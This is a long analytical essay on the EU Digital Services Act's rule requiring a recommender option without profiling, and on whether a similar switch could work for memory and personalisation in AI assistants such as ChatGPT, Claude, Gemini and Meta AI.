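# The EU rule on feeds without profiling as a model for switching off personalisation in AI assistants

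## The EU rule on feeds without profiling, and the question it raises for assistants

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or display what other people put on the internet. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling. A recommender system is an automated system that suggests information to users or decides its order and prominence, such as the software that fills a social media feed. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The DSA's definition comes from Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Someone in the EU who does not want TikTok to guess their interests can therefore switch to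 a feed that does not use profiling.

AI assistants such as ChatGPT now also build profiles of their users from earlier conversations and reactions to answers. If people may refuse a feed based on a profile, should they also be able to refuse an assistant based on one, and would the same rule work? The answer could be yes to the first question and no to the second, because Article 38 was designed around ranked lists of other people's posts, whereas an assistant mostly writes its own text. The question has some legal urgency because the European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT had joined the services with the strictest duties and had until January 2027 to comply.

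### A law in tiers

The DSA gives a service more duties the more it does with other people's content and the more people it reaches. Every intermediary has some duties, hosting services have more, and online platforms, which are hosts that also spread their users' content to the public, have more still. Eubelius' *EU reaches agreement on Digital Services Act* (2022), a law firm's guide, gives internet access providers and cloud hosting as examples of the lower tiers; social networks and marketplaces are platforms. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from some duties. Very large platforms and search engines have the most, and Article 38 applies only to them.

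The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population. Under the text of the act that the Council of the European Union (2022) prepared for adoption, this number includes everyone who uses the service or views its content, with or without an account. Providers publish their figures at least every six months. The Commission then designates the service by formal decision and notifies the provider. The extra duties begin four months after that notice. A service loses its designation only after a full year below the threshold.

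Whether Article 38 applies to a service depends only on its reach, not on how much it knows about its users, so a small video app with a detailed profile of every viewer has no duty under it. The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, justify the threshold by the influence of very large services on public debate and trade, and by the disproportionate harm that their failures can do across the Union. This reasoning is a slightly awkward basis for a right to refuse a profile, since a person might want that right from a small service just as much as from a large one.

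The Commission alone enforces Article 38. Most other platform duties are enforced by the country where the provider has its main establishment, and each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator to lead enforcement. The Commission may also enforce those duties against very large platforms, and once it opens proceedings, the national authority must leave the case to the Commission. Users can complain to the coordinator in their own country and claim compensation in court for damage caused by an infringement. National courts have also become a separate route of enforcement, as in a Dutch case against Meta over the choice of feed on its apps.

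The Commission can fine a provider up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, and up to 1% for supplying misleading information. When the Commission finds a breach of the duties reserved for very large services, the provider must also draw up a plan to end the breach and commit to an independent audit of that plan. This audit is in addition to the one that every very large service must pay for at least once a year.

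### What Articles 38, 27 and 25 require

Article 38 is a single sentence, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*. It requires providers to supply "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that does not use profiling. An app that runs separate systems for its main feed, short videos and search box therefore needs an alternative for all three. The law firm Freshfields, in *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), takes the article to mean that people must be able to use the service without the system drawing any insight about them beyond the personal data they entered themselves. The article sets no standard for the quality of the alternative, and it does not specify which version a new user sees first or how long a choice lasts.

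The Council's 2022 text of the article named only platforms, although recital 94, which explains the article, already covered search engines. The published article names both. The inclusion of search engines matters for ChatGPT because the Commission designated it as one.

Article 38 builds on Article 27, which covers online platforms in general. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. The explanation must cover which criteria weigh most in deciding what a user sees, and the reasons for their relative importance. Where the platform offers several options for ordering information, it must let users select and change their preferred one at any time, using a control that is directly and easily accessible from the part of the interface where the ordering happens.

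However, Article 27 does not require a platform to have more than one option. Urbano Reviglio and Matteo Fabbri, two researchers on platform regulation, point out in *Navigating the Digital Services Act* (2024) that an ordinary platform can leave users without any such control by declaring a single system. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to have a second option, so they must also provide a control.

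Article 25 covers the design of the screens on which people make such choices. It forbids platforms to use designs that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Such designs are known as dark patterns. The article lists practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines: giving one choice more prominence than another, asking again after the user has decided, and making a service harder to leave than to join. Recital 67 adds default settings that are very difficult to change. But the prohibition does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. That exception may be wide here, since much of what a company does with a profile falls under the GDPR.

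Both of these supporting articles refer to online platforms but not search engines. Freshfields expressly concludes that the duty to explain parameters in the terms and conditions does not cover search engines. Recital 94 partly fills this gap by calling for both platforms and search engines to offer choices without profiling that users can reach directly from the interface where the recommendations appear. But a recital guides the interpretation of an article and creates no duty of its own.

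Recital 70 gives the purpose of these provisions. Platforms should make sure that users know how recommender systems affect what they see, "and can influence how information is presented to them". This most naturally means that users should have the influence, but it could also mean that the systems do the influencing and users need only know about it. Pingen's summary of the European Parliament's position of January 2022, in the law journal *eucrim*, gives the passage roughly the second sense. The comma in the final text supports the first reading, as does the right in Article 27 to select and modify an option. The aim is still wider than the rule, because a user who can only turn profiling off has some influence over a feed but little precise control.

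### From the draft of 2020 to the feeds of 2023

The Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) on 15 December 2020. Article 29 of the draft would have required only very large platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems and provide at least one option without profiling. The freedom-of-expression group ARTICLE 19 welcomed this in its *Regulation of recommender systems in the EU* (2021), but said it did not go far enough. The group wanted users to have more choice and see a wider range of content. It also wanted the "unbundling" of hosting from curation, so that a person could keep an account on one platform and let another company choose what to show them.

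Parliament did not go that far. The revised Article 29 kept the option without profiling and entitled users to select and change their preferred option at any time, for each system that orders information, according to a Euractiv report by Luca Bertuzzi quoted in *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own version on 25 November 2021, and Parliament adopted its amendments on 20 January 2022, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Agrees Draft Digital Services Act*. Negotiators reached a deal in April 2022.

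The final act split the single draft article into two. Article 27 requires online platforms generally to explain their recommender systems and provide a control. Article 38 requires only the largest services to offer an option without profiling. The European Parliament's summary *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives 16 November 2022 as the date the act entered into force and 17 February 2024 as the date it began to apply generally, but designated services had to comply sooner. The Commission named the first 19 in April 2023. Wikipedia's *Digital Services Act* lists 17 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Amazon's store, and two search engines, Google Search and Bing. Their duties began on 25 August 2023.

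The law let each provider decide what would replace the profile. BPCC, the British-Polish chamber of commerce, described the usual replacement at the time as an old-fashioned feed of friends' posts in chronological order. Meta announced in August 2023 that Europeans could choose to see Stories and Reels, its short-video format, only from accounts they follow and in chronological order, and to get search results based only on the words they typed. On TikTok, whose main feed shows mostly strangers' videos, people who switched off personalisation would instead see videos popular where they live and around the world.

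A feed of followed accounts still reflects the user's tastes, but through a list the user chose deliberately. A popularity feed uses almost nothing about the individual and shows what is popular with other users, adjusted mainly by country. The first is of little use to someone who follows almost nobody, and the second may be of little use to someone with unusual interests. The companies understood both to satisfy Article 38, which suggests that the phrase "not based on profiling" leaves much open about the service users receive when they refuse profiling.

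Early practice also fell short of recital 70. Reviglio and Fabbri found in 2024 that Instagram and TikTok users could opt for non-personalised content and filter out certain words or hashtags. Both companies had also published explanations of their systems, Instagram's in some detail. But neither app let users change the parameters described in those explanations, and the researchers warned of "transparency washing", in which companies disclose how their systems work instead of giving users control over them.

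### Assistants that remember and learn

An assistant can adapt to a person in two main ways, through memory and through preference learning. Memory is information about a user that the assistant keeps from earlier conversations or connected accounts and uses in later conversations. For example, someone who mentions in March that they are vegetarian gets recipes without meat in June. Preference learning means adjusting the assistant's behaviour based on evidence of what users like. That evidence may come from one user, who keeps asking for shorter answers and begins to get them without asking. It may also come from many users, when a company trains one shared model on their conversations and ratings (pooled training). A user can also state a wish, such as "answer briefly", and this declared preference requires no guess by the system. A personalisation switch, the control that would correspond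 to the non-profiled option, stops an assistant from using memory and learned preferences about the user. It does not undo pooled training, which has already shaped the model that everyone shares.

Whether the rule for feeds can serve as a model for switching off personalisation in assistants depends on seven concepts. Most have a fairly settled meaning for feeds, or have at least been applied in practice since 2023, but each raises a new difficulty for assistants.

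| Notion | In a feed | The difficulty with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling | The system predicts which posts will hold a user's interest | Storing a fact that the user stated may involve no prediction; using it to guess at other wishes may |
| Recommender system | Software picks and orders items that already exist | The assistant composes an answer, and may or may not suggest or rank anything in it |
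| Access | A control sits beside the feed | A conversation has no obvious place for one |
| Persistence | The choice should survive closing the app | It would have to hold across new chats, devices and replacement models |
| Remaining service | Followed accounts or popular posts fill the screen | No equally plain substitute exists, and users may want to keep their declared preferences |
| Proof | A tester can compare what two accounts see | Answers vary from one attempt to the next even when nothing personal enters them |
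| Default | Article 38 allows the profiled feed to come first | Memory may start to accumulate before the user has thought about it |

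## How an AI assistant adapts to its user

The language model behind an AI assistant usually has the same weights for every user. These are numbers that a company sets during training, and they normally stay fixed while people chat. The assistant therefore adapts to each person mainly through the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it writes. The user's own message may be only a small part of the prompt, because the company's software can add notes from earlier chats, a passage from an old conversation or a calendar appointment.

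Suppose someone has spent months asking an assistant about knee pain, a tight budget and vegetarian cooking, then opens a new chat and types "plan my weekend". From those three words alone, the model can only plan for an average person, with a long hill walk, dinner at a popular grill and a paid exhibition. The other information the company holds about the user could improve the plan. But that information is stored in several places, so a switch that blocks access to one may leave the others in use.

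### What the user states and what the assistant saves

An assistant can adapt to the user within a conversation without a memory feature. Each time the user sends a message, the software also sends the model the earlier messages in that chat, or as many as fit. If the user mentions a bad knee, the assistant can suggest a swim instead of a hill walk for the rest of the chat. The messages usually stay in the chat history, where the user can delete them. A new chat starts without them unless another feature retrieves them.

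An assistant has some information about the user even in a new chat. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the Gemini assistant always collects location data. By default, it uses the general area of the user's internet address, or the home and work addresses in their account. The plan can therefore suit the user's town and its weather even if the assistant remembers nothing about the user.

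Users can write down declared preferences for all future chats. Google's help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* (copy from August 2026) gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes". ChatGPT has a similar feature called custom instructions. The company stores the text with the account, and its software can add it to the prompt of each new chat. The user can read, edit or delete the exact text stored. In the weekend plan, the vegetarian instruction removes meat from any meal cooked at home. Read literally, it covers only recipes, so the model still has to infer that the user would not enjoy the grill either.

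An assistant's memory often consists of short notes, called saved memories. A user can ask for one ("remember that I'm vegan"), but the assistant can also save details without being asked. Meta's assistant, Meta AI, then shows "Memory updated" under the message, according to a March 2026 copy of a Meta help page. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, files its notes by topic during the chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the example of a deadline that changes in one chat and is already updated in the next. For the weekend plan, one note might record a sore left knee and another a limit of €50. The assistant would then drop the hill walk and the paid exhibition. The user can delete notes one at a time.

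The companies treat sensitive subjects, such as knee pain, differently. Anthropic does not store health topics in Claude's memory unless the user turns on a separate setting. It never stores some other details, such as immigration status, even if the user asks. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats when its Memory feature is on. Meta AI may require an explicit request before it saves details on certain topics. After the same months of chats, one assistant could therefore suggest a swim and another a hill walk.

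### Summaries and searches of old chats

Saved notes leave out most of what a user has said. A company can use more of it by summarising old chats or searching them.

A summary condenses many conversations into a short text that can go into each new prompt. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page in a copy from October 2026, describes an "improved memory" that continually updates such a summary, while the older version keeps a list of notes. Claude's older memory, which a small number of organisations still use, rewrites its summary every 24 hours. A summary can also contain conclusions that the user never stated. Months of questions about cheap lentil dishes and sore joints might become "prefers quiet, inexpensive weekends at home", which could be wrong about someone who stays home only because of a bad knee. ChatGPT users can correct the summary, but OpenAI says the summary may omit details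 that the assistant can still draw on.

Searching uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Anthropic uses this method when Claude searches past chats. In a common design, the software splits the old chats into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts a search phrase the same way, picks the passages whose lists are closest to that of the phrase, and copies their text into the prompt.

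A search for "plan my weekend" can miss the knee problem, because the phrase has little in common with a passage about swelling after exercise. The model may need to search for "health limits" or "favourite activities" instead. A summary that already mentions the knee avoids this, but a search can recover details that a summary loses, for example that a physiotherapist allowed swimming and flat cycling but advised against stairs. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches the user's history only when past context is likely to help. The same request may therefore get a more personal answer on one day than on another.

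Some users want an assistant to keep what they have told it to remember but ignore the rest of their past chats. In *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum (copy stored in August 2026), a user complained that the separate switch for past chats had disappeared from the phone, desktop and web versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's support staff had replied that it was still there. OpenAI's help page explains what the switch does "if your settings include" it, so the user and the staff may both have been right about different accounts. One complaint does not show how many people lost the switch, but the user's wish was reasonable, and a single switch for all memory cannot meet it.

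### Connected accounts and profiles from other services

An assistant can also use information that the user never typed into a chat. Google's Personal Intelligence feature links Gemini to Gmail, Calendar, Photos, YouTube and the user's searches. In March 2026, Google offered it only to paying adults in the United States, who had to opt in and choose which apps to connect. ChatGPT can also use information from connected Google apps when Memory is on. For the weekend, an assistant might find a physiotherapy appointment on Saturday at ten in the user's calendar and a voucher for the swimming pool in an email.

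An email or appointment stays in the service it came from, but its details may also end up in a chat or saved memory. Disconnecting the service stops new access but does not remove those details. Google tells users to both disconnect the app and delete the relevant chats, because Gemini could otherwise find the information in whichever place remains. With OpenAI, too, disconnecting a Google app does not automatically delete chats or saved memories.

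Some memory stores cover only one subject or product. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT* reported in May 2026 that users could connect bank accounts and save "financial memories", which ChatGPT would use only in conversations about money. A weekend plan depends on money but isn't obviously about it, so this user's budget might or might not be included in the prompt. OpenAI's browser, Atlas, keeps its own memories of the pages a person visits, with controls separate from ChatGPT's.

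Meta already has profiles of many people who use its assistant. Meta AI personalises answers with the user's age, gender and interests, and Meta infers those interests from the posts and ads people view or interact with on its other products. Someone who watches cooking videos on Instagram and asks Meta AI to plan their weekend might be offered a cookery class, even if they have never mentioned cooking to it. Depending on the region, Meta can also use conversations with its AI to personalise content and ads, so information can pass from the assistant back to the feed.

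### How the pieces become one prompt

Before the model writes anything, the software combines the selected pieces into one prompt. The example below is invented, and products differ in how they word and order the pieces.

| Part of the prompt | Text for the weekend request | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|
| Company instructions and context | Give practical answers. Today is Friday. The user is in Ghent. | The company's systems and the user's location |
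| Declared preference | Always give me vegetarian recipes. | Account settings |
| Saved memories | Sore left knee. Wants to spend at most €50 at weekends. | Memory store |
| Retrieved passage | The physiotherapist allows swimming and flat cycling but advises against stairs. | An old chat |
| Connected data | Physiotherapy on Saturday at 10:00. Pool voucher valid until Sunday. | Calendar and email |
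| New request | Plan my weekend. | The current chat |

The model might now suggest physiotherapy on Saturday morning, a swim with the voucher afterwards and a lentil curry at home. On Sunday it could suggest a flat bicycle ride to a free museum that has a lift. The model's weights have not changed. If the software leaves out the four middle rows, the model suggests the hill walk and the grill again.

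Once everything is in one text, it is hard to tell which piece produced which part of the answer. The swim could come from the note, the physiotherapist's advice or the voucher. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources of personal context under a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Google says that Gemini's label for saved information occasionally appears by mistake.

Memory can also affect what an assistant finds on the web. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details when it words a web search, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. A user who asks for a weekend plan might then see only vegetarian cafés, because ChatGPT didn't search for any others.

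### Learning what one user prefers

Notes and passages supply facts, but people also have tastes that they never put into words. One user likes a plan for every hour, and another prefers two loose suggestions. A developer can learn such tastes by showing people two answers to the same request and recording which one they choose. A standard formula for predicting these choices, with a term added for the individual user, is:

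P(y1 preferred to y2 | x, u) = σ(r(x, y1, u) − r(x, y2, u))

Here x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are two possible answers, and P is the probability that the user prefers y1. What the system holds about the user's preferences is u, which could be a written description, a record of earlier choices or a list of numbers learned from them. The reward function r scores how well each answer suits that user and prompt. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

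During training, the developer adjusts r until it gives high probabilities to the choices that people actually made. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so if a user rates everything generously, the extra points on both answers cancel out. The assistant can then write several answers and show the one with the highest score, or the developer can train the model to write high-scoring answers directly.

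For the weekend request, let y1 be the swim with a home-cooked curry and y2 the hill walk with dinner at the grill. Suppose r gives y1 a score of 2 and y2 a score of −1 for the user with the sore knee. The difference is 3, so that user should choose the swim about 95% of the time. For everyone else, suppose the scores are 0.5 and 1. The difference is −0.5, so they should choose the swim about 38% of the time.

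Dropping u leaves one score for the whole population:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

If one person in ten resembles the user with the sore knee, their strong preference raises the swim's share of wins across all comparisons only from 38% to about 44% (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.38). A shared reward fitted to those comparisons still gives the hill walk a slightly higher score. An assistant that always picks the higher score will then recommend the walk to everyone, including the user who would reject it 19 times out of 20.

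However, x can still contain personal information after u is dropped. If the prompt contains the note about the knee, even a shared reward can favour the swim, because most people would agree that it suits someone with a sore knee. A company can therefore personalise answers without learning a separate reward for each user. The help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly describe this kind of personalisation, in which the assistant consults notes, summaries and old chats. A switch that removed u but left those notes in the prompt would change very little.

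A per-user reward would also be harder to inspect than a note. If the system stores u as a list of numbers, the company can delete it with the rest of the account data, but the user cannot read it or correct a mistake in it. A written description would avoid that problem, though it might capture less.

### What everyone's chats teach the shared model

Pooled training can use the formula without u, or other methods. Human reviewers assess a sample of Gemini chats and suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve its models. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business and education accounts. Meta also uses conversations with its assistant to improve its AI.

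Such training might teach the model that people generally like weekend plans with a free morning and an alternative for rain. The user with the sore knee then gets plans like this even in a chat without memory. What the model learned is stored in its weights, mixed with the influence of millions of other conversations. Deleting a chat removes the company's copy but not the chat's influence on a model already trained on it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the chat, which no company could easily do for every request.

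### Not using, deleting and not training

A user who regrets discussing their knee might want the assistant to stop mentioning it, the company to erase what they said, or future models not to be trained on it. The assistants have different controls for each of these.

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a subject but leaves the original chat in place. Turning Memory off doesn't delete past chats either, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it back on. With Claude's "pause" option, conversations held during the pause never enter its memory, even after the user resumes it. Someone who switches memory off for a difficult month may therefore later find that month's conversations reflected in ChatGPT's memory, but not in Claude's.

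Even with memory off, ChatGPT may use limited context from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI treats this as separate from personalisation. Turning memory off therefore stops the assistant from using earlier conversations to tailor ordinary answers, but the company may still use them for other purposes.

Deletion often takes several steps. To remove every mention of the knee from ChatGPT, the user has to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for another 30 days. Deleting a conversation with Claude does not delete any memory that came from it, but the user can delete that memory separately. If human reviewers have seen a Google chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even after the user deletes their activity. Google disconnects chats from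 the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

A training opt-out need not affect memory. A ChatGPT user can switch off "Improve the model for everyone" and still get a weekend plan that takes account of their knee. Google links the two more closely. Its Keep activity setting controls both whether Gemini saves chats and whether Google trains on them, and turning it off also disables some connected apps. A person who wants those apps must therefore accept training. Even with Keep activity off, Google may use the previous 24 hours of chats for improvement if the user sends feedback. Gemini's settings also do not control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

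Temporary chats combine some of these protections, but they can still be personalised. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, in a copy from October 2026, such a chat can use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message. It creates no new memories and OpenAI does not train on it, though the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and loses these protections. Meta launched a stricter version, Incognito Chat, in May 2026. It runs in a secure environment that Meta cannot read, according to the company's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*.

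### What current assistants keep and what their controls stop

It is unclear whether Gemini's memory is on by default in Europe. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported in 2026 that it was. heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features*, from the same year, describes what Gemini can remember if users have activated the setting. Google names consent as its legal basis for Memory in the EU, which fits better with a feature that users turn on themselves.

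The dates in the table are those of the company pages or the copies consulted. If a cell gives a different date, that date applies to that entry.

| | ChatGPT, October 2026 | Claude, November 2026 | Gemini, October 2026 | Meta AI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps or draws on | Custom instructions, saved memories, summary, past chats, files, connected apps | Memory topics, project memory, past chats | Instructions, memory summary, past chats, connected apps | Saved details, chats, profile, activity on Meta's other products |
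| On by default | Varies by plan and region | Memory on individual plans; chat search on paid plans. Sensitive topics are off | Reports differ on Memory in Europe (2026). Personal Intelligence is opt-in (March 2026, US) | Automatic saving of some details; use of profile and activity |
| Memory off | Stops personalisation from memory. Past chats remain, as do rare safety uses | Pausing stops use and saving. Chat search has its own switch | Stops personalisation from past chats. Saved instructions are separate | Users can delete individual details |
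| Temporary chat | Creates no memories. Uses existing ones unless "Unpersonalized" | Incognito chat stays out of history and memory | Stays out of later personalisation and training. Google keeps it for 72 hours | Incognito Chat is not saved and Meta cannot read it (May 2026) |
| Deletion | Separate steps for memories, chats, files and apps | "Reset" erases all memories. Deleting a chat does not | Deleting a chat stops its use for personalisation. Reviewed copies remain for up to three years | A deleted detail may still come up from recent chats. Users can delete all chats (June 2026) |
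| Training opt-out | A separate setting for personal accounts | Not among the memory controls | Keep activity off. This also disables some apps | Meta uses chats to improve its AI |

A user can also turn memory off for a single chat before sending the first message. Claude then neither uses memory in that chat nor adds to it. This option is easy to confuse with incognito mode, but the chat stays in the history, and Claude can still find it when searching from other conversations.

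### Agents that read email and make purchases

A personal agent is an assistant that carries out tasks in other services, often while the user is away. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can send email, book travel and pay for purchases. OpenAI launched its own agents, Dots, the same month and extended them to the European Economic Area on 2 December (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Google has a similar feature, Tasks in Gemini.

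When planning a weekend, such an agent could read an email about the pool closing early, move the swim to Sunday, order lentils and invite a friend to dinner. It might also store what the friend cannot eat, since Meta gives friends' dietary restrictions as an example of what Muse retains. The agent would then hold information about someone who may never have used it and has no way to switch off its memory.

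| Agent and date | Access | Defaults and conditions | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, September 2026 | Its own cloud computer, a browser, email and payments | Meta may use queries unless the user opts out | Asks before sending email or buying. Users can have it forget details, disconnect services and opt out of training |
| Dots, September and December 2026 | Its own computer and the apps the user connects | On by default for ChatGPT Enterprise (December) | Custom rules and a separate check before it acts |
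| Tasks in Gemini, October 2026 | Remote browser and computer, connected apps and chosen local files | Works only with Keep activity on | Users can stop a task, limit permissions and delete browser data |

Permission to act is separate from permission to remember. Users of Meta's Muse agent can let it read their email without letting it send any, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that they can limit permissions to a particular task, purchase or period. An agent with read-only access can still learn a great deal from an inbox, and one with no long-term memory could still spend money if the user has authorised it. Axios also reports that Meta executives worry that people who must approve every small action will start approving requests without thinking. Muse therefore doesn't ask again before carrying out lower-risk tasks that the user has already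 authorised.

Agents also make deletion harder, because completing a task often means giving information to someone else. A restaurant may need the user's name, and a shop may need their address. Google warns that deleting Gemini activity does not delete data that other apps have received. If the agent emails a friend that the user's knee hurts, the user can delete the agent's note and its record of the task, but the friend still has the email.

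## What counts as profiling in a feed and in an assistant

Article 38 gives users an option that is not based on profiling, but that option can still be personalised or use personal data. If the same rule applied to assistants, the amount of memory users could refuse would depend on what "profiling" covers. A note that a user is vegetarian, an archive of their chats and a guess that they like quiet weekends are all personal data, but they may not all count as profiling.

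### The definition and its elements

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include analysing or predicting someone's work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), by the Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection, divides the definition into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its objective is to evaluate something about a person.

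Feeds and assistants are automated and nearly always handle personal data. An activity can still count as profiling if it involves some human input. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) note in *The EU Digital Services Act*, a draft paper on online advertising, that tracking cookies and similar identifiers are personal data, so a service can profile even someone who never logs in.

Most disputes are therefore about evaluation, which the Working Party took to imply some assessment or judgement of a person. A business that sorts its customers by age to get an overview of them as a group is not profiling, because it draws no conclusion about any individual. It would be profiling if it used the same list to guess which customers would want a cruise.

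It is less clear whether evaluation requires an inference, meaning a conclusion that goes beyond the data. The 2010 Council of Europe recommendation that inspired the GDPR's definition does not count processing without inference as profiling. But the Working Party observed that the two definitions are not identical, and the words "in particular" in Article 4(4) make prediction an example of evaluation rather than a requirement. A company that grades users on known facts, such as how often they pay late, could therefore be profiling them even if it predicts nothing.

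### Personalisation, storage and automated decisions

A service is personalised if it differs from one person to the next. An app that shows Dutch menus to someone who chose Dutch is personalised, but it doesn't profile them, because it doesn't evaluate them. Profiling can also happen without personalisation. A data broker that sorts people into interest groups and sells the lists is profiling them, even if it offers them no service.

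Storing data is processing, so the GDPR applies to it, but a chat history that the user can scroll through is not in itself an evaluation. The company's purpose also matters, because it can keep the same history for the user's convenience or to build a profile. The Working Party described three possible stages of profiling: collecting data, analysing it for correlations, and applying a correlation to an individual. A company must comply with the GDPR at each stage.

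The EDPB (2025), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, has published draft guidelines on how the DSA and the GDPR fit together. They state that while a user has profiling switched off, a provider may not keep building a profile to have better recommendations ready if the user switches back, even if the user switches several times a day. DOT Europe (2025), a trade association for internet companies, replied that the DSA does not restrict such profiling if it complies with data protection law, and that the EDPB has no mandate to interpret the DSA.

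The wording of Article 38 favours the industry, since it concerns only what the option is based on. But the EDPB also relies on the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which is within its remit. The difference matters in practice for assistants, because Claude's pause option fits the EDPB's view much better than ChatGPT's Memory switch, which allows chats held while it is off to be used for later memories.

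An automated decision need not involve profiling. The Working Party's example is a speeding fine issued automatically on a camera's evidence. The fine would involve profiling if its size depended on the driver's habits over time. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The EDPB thinks some recommendations, such as those for jobs or housing, might fall under this rule, while DOT Europe argues that content a user can freely ignore does not. Article 38 avoids this dispute because it has no threshold of harm, so users are entitled to an alternative without profiling even if the profile only determines which video they see next.

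### Where the line falls in a feed

Ranking by overall popularity is the easiest case to classify. The EDPB gives the example of an online shop that shows every visitor its bestsellers first, without knowing anything about the visitor, and concludes that such a recommendation uses no personal data. The sales figures come from individual purchases, but adding them up does not evaluate any individual. Most large platforms instead analyse a user's past behaviour, often together with other users' behaviour, to predict what will hold that user's attention. The EDPB treats this kind of analysis as profiling.

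Answering a search for "tennis rackets" is similar to showing the bestseller list. The system needs the search words, but it can match them to products without considering who typed them. For a similar reason, Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not count contextual advertising, such as an advert for rackets on a tennis website, as profiling. But if the shop reorders the results because this customer usually buys cheap things, that reordering is profiling.

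A chronological feed of followed accounts uses personal data, and the list of accounts may reveal a great deal. However, the user made the list and the software only follows it. The Brussels digital rights group EDRi, in its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which concerns YouTube, mentions such feeds as the way some platforms complied and does not object to them. Yet its own definition is fairly strict, requiring that the collection and automated analysis of personal data not determine what users see or in what order. A platform that ranked the same accounts by how often the user likes their posts would be profiling, as would one that treated each follow as a clue to other interests.

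It is hard to say whether selecting content by language or country counts as profiling. Someone who picks Dutch in the settings has declared a preference, and the Working Party accepted that sorting people by known characteristics does not necessarily lead to profiling. But TikTok's feed without personalisation includes videos popular where the user lives, presumably because people in one country tend to like similar things. The Working Party described profiling as often inferring something about a person from others who appear statistically similar, and a national popularity list does this very crudely. The EDPB's chapter on recommender systems does not settle the question. Regulators seem unlikely to treat national lists as profiling, because that would leave platforms with little except worldwide hits.

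An app can also profile a person using only what they watch in the current session. Suppose a viewer with no history finishes three cooking videos and the app offers a fourth. The definition has no minimum period, so an app that estimates the viewer's interests from those three videos is profiling, even if it deletes the estimate when the viewer leaves. An app that only looks for something similar to the video on the screen may be doing no more than the contextual advertiser does. The difference is whether the app responds to the video or keeps a running estimate of the viewer, and neither the EDPB nor EDRi explains how many clicks it takes before a response to videos becomes an estimate of the person.

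### Declared and inferred preferences

A system does not have to guess a preference that the user states. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of someone who declares that they are gay. A company that uses this declaration to target adverts at them has arguably not evaluated anything, and so has not profiled them. In another of their examples, Alice, a 12-year-old, writes on her social media page that she likes horses. The DSA bans showing children adverts based on profiling, but the platform is probably still allowed to show her adverts about horses.

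These examples concern advertising, but the DSA uses the same GDPR definition for adverts and recommender systems. The argument about the meaning of "evaluate" is persuasive. It also shows how little protection the word gives people who talk freely about themselves, since Alice presumably wrote about horses for her friends, not for a riding school.

Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on targeting of social media users*, a summary of earlier draft guidance, distinguishes data that people provide, data that a company observes as they use a service, and data that it infers, typically by profiling. These categories are useful, but they describe where data comes from, while the definition of profiling depends on what the company does with it. A company that guesses someone's politics from the diet they mentioned has profiled them, even though it used only what they told it.

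### A wider sentence in the Amazon judgment

The General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), which rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation, contains a broader description of Article 38. The court quoted the GDPR's definition. Two paragraphs later, it wrote that people can choose to see only products selected "without any reliance on the collection of their personal data". If that sentence stated the rule, the non-profiled option could use much less information:

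| What determines the feed | Under the GDPR definition | Under the court's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall popularity | Allowed | Allowed |
| Language chosen in the settings | Allowed | Doubtful, because the platform stores the choice |
| The user's country | Probably allowed | Probably not allowed |
| The search just typed | Allowed | Doubtful, unless typing is not "collection" |
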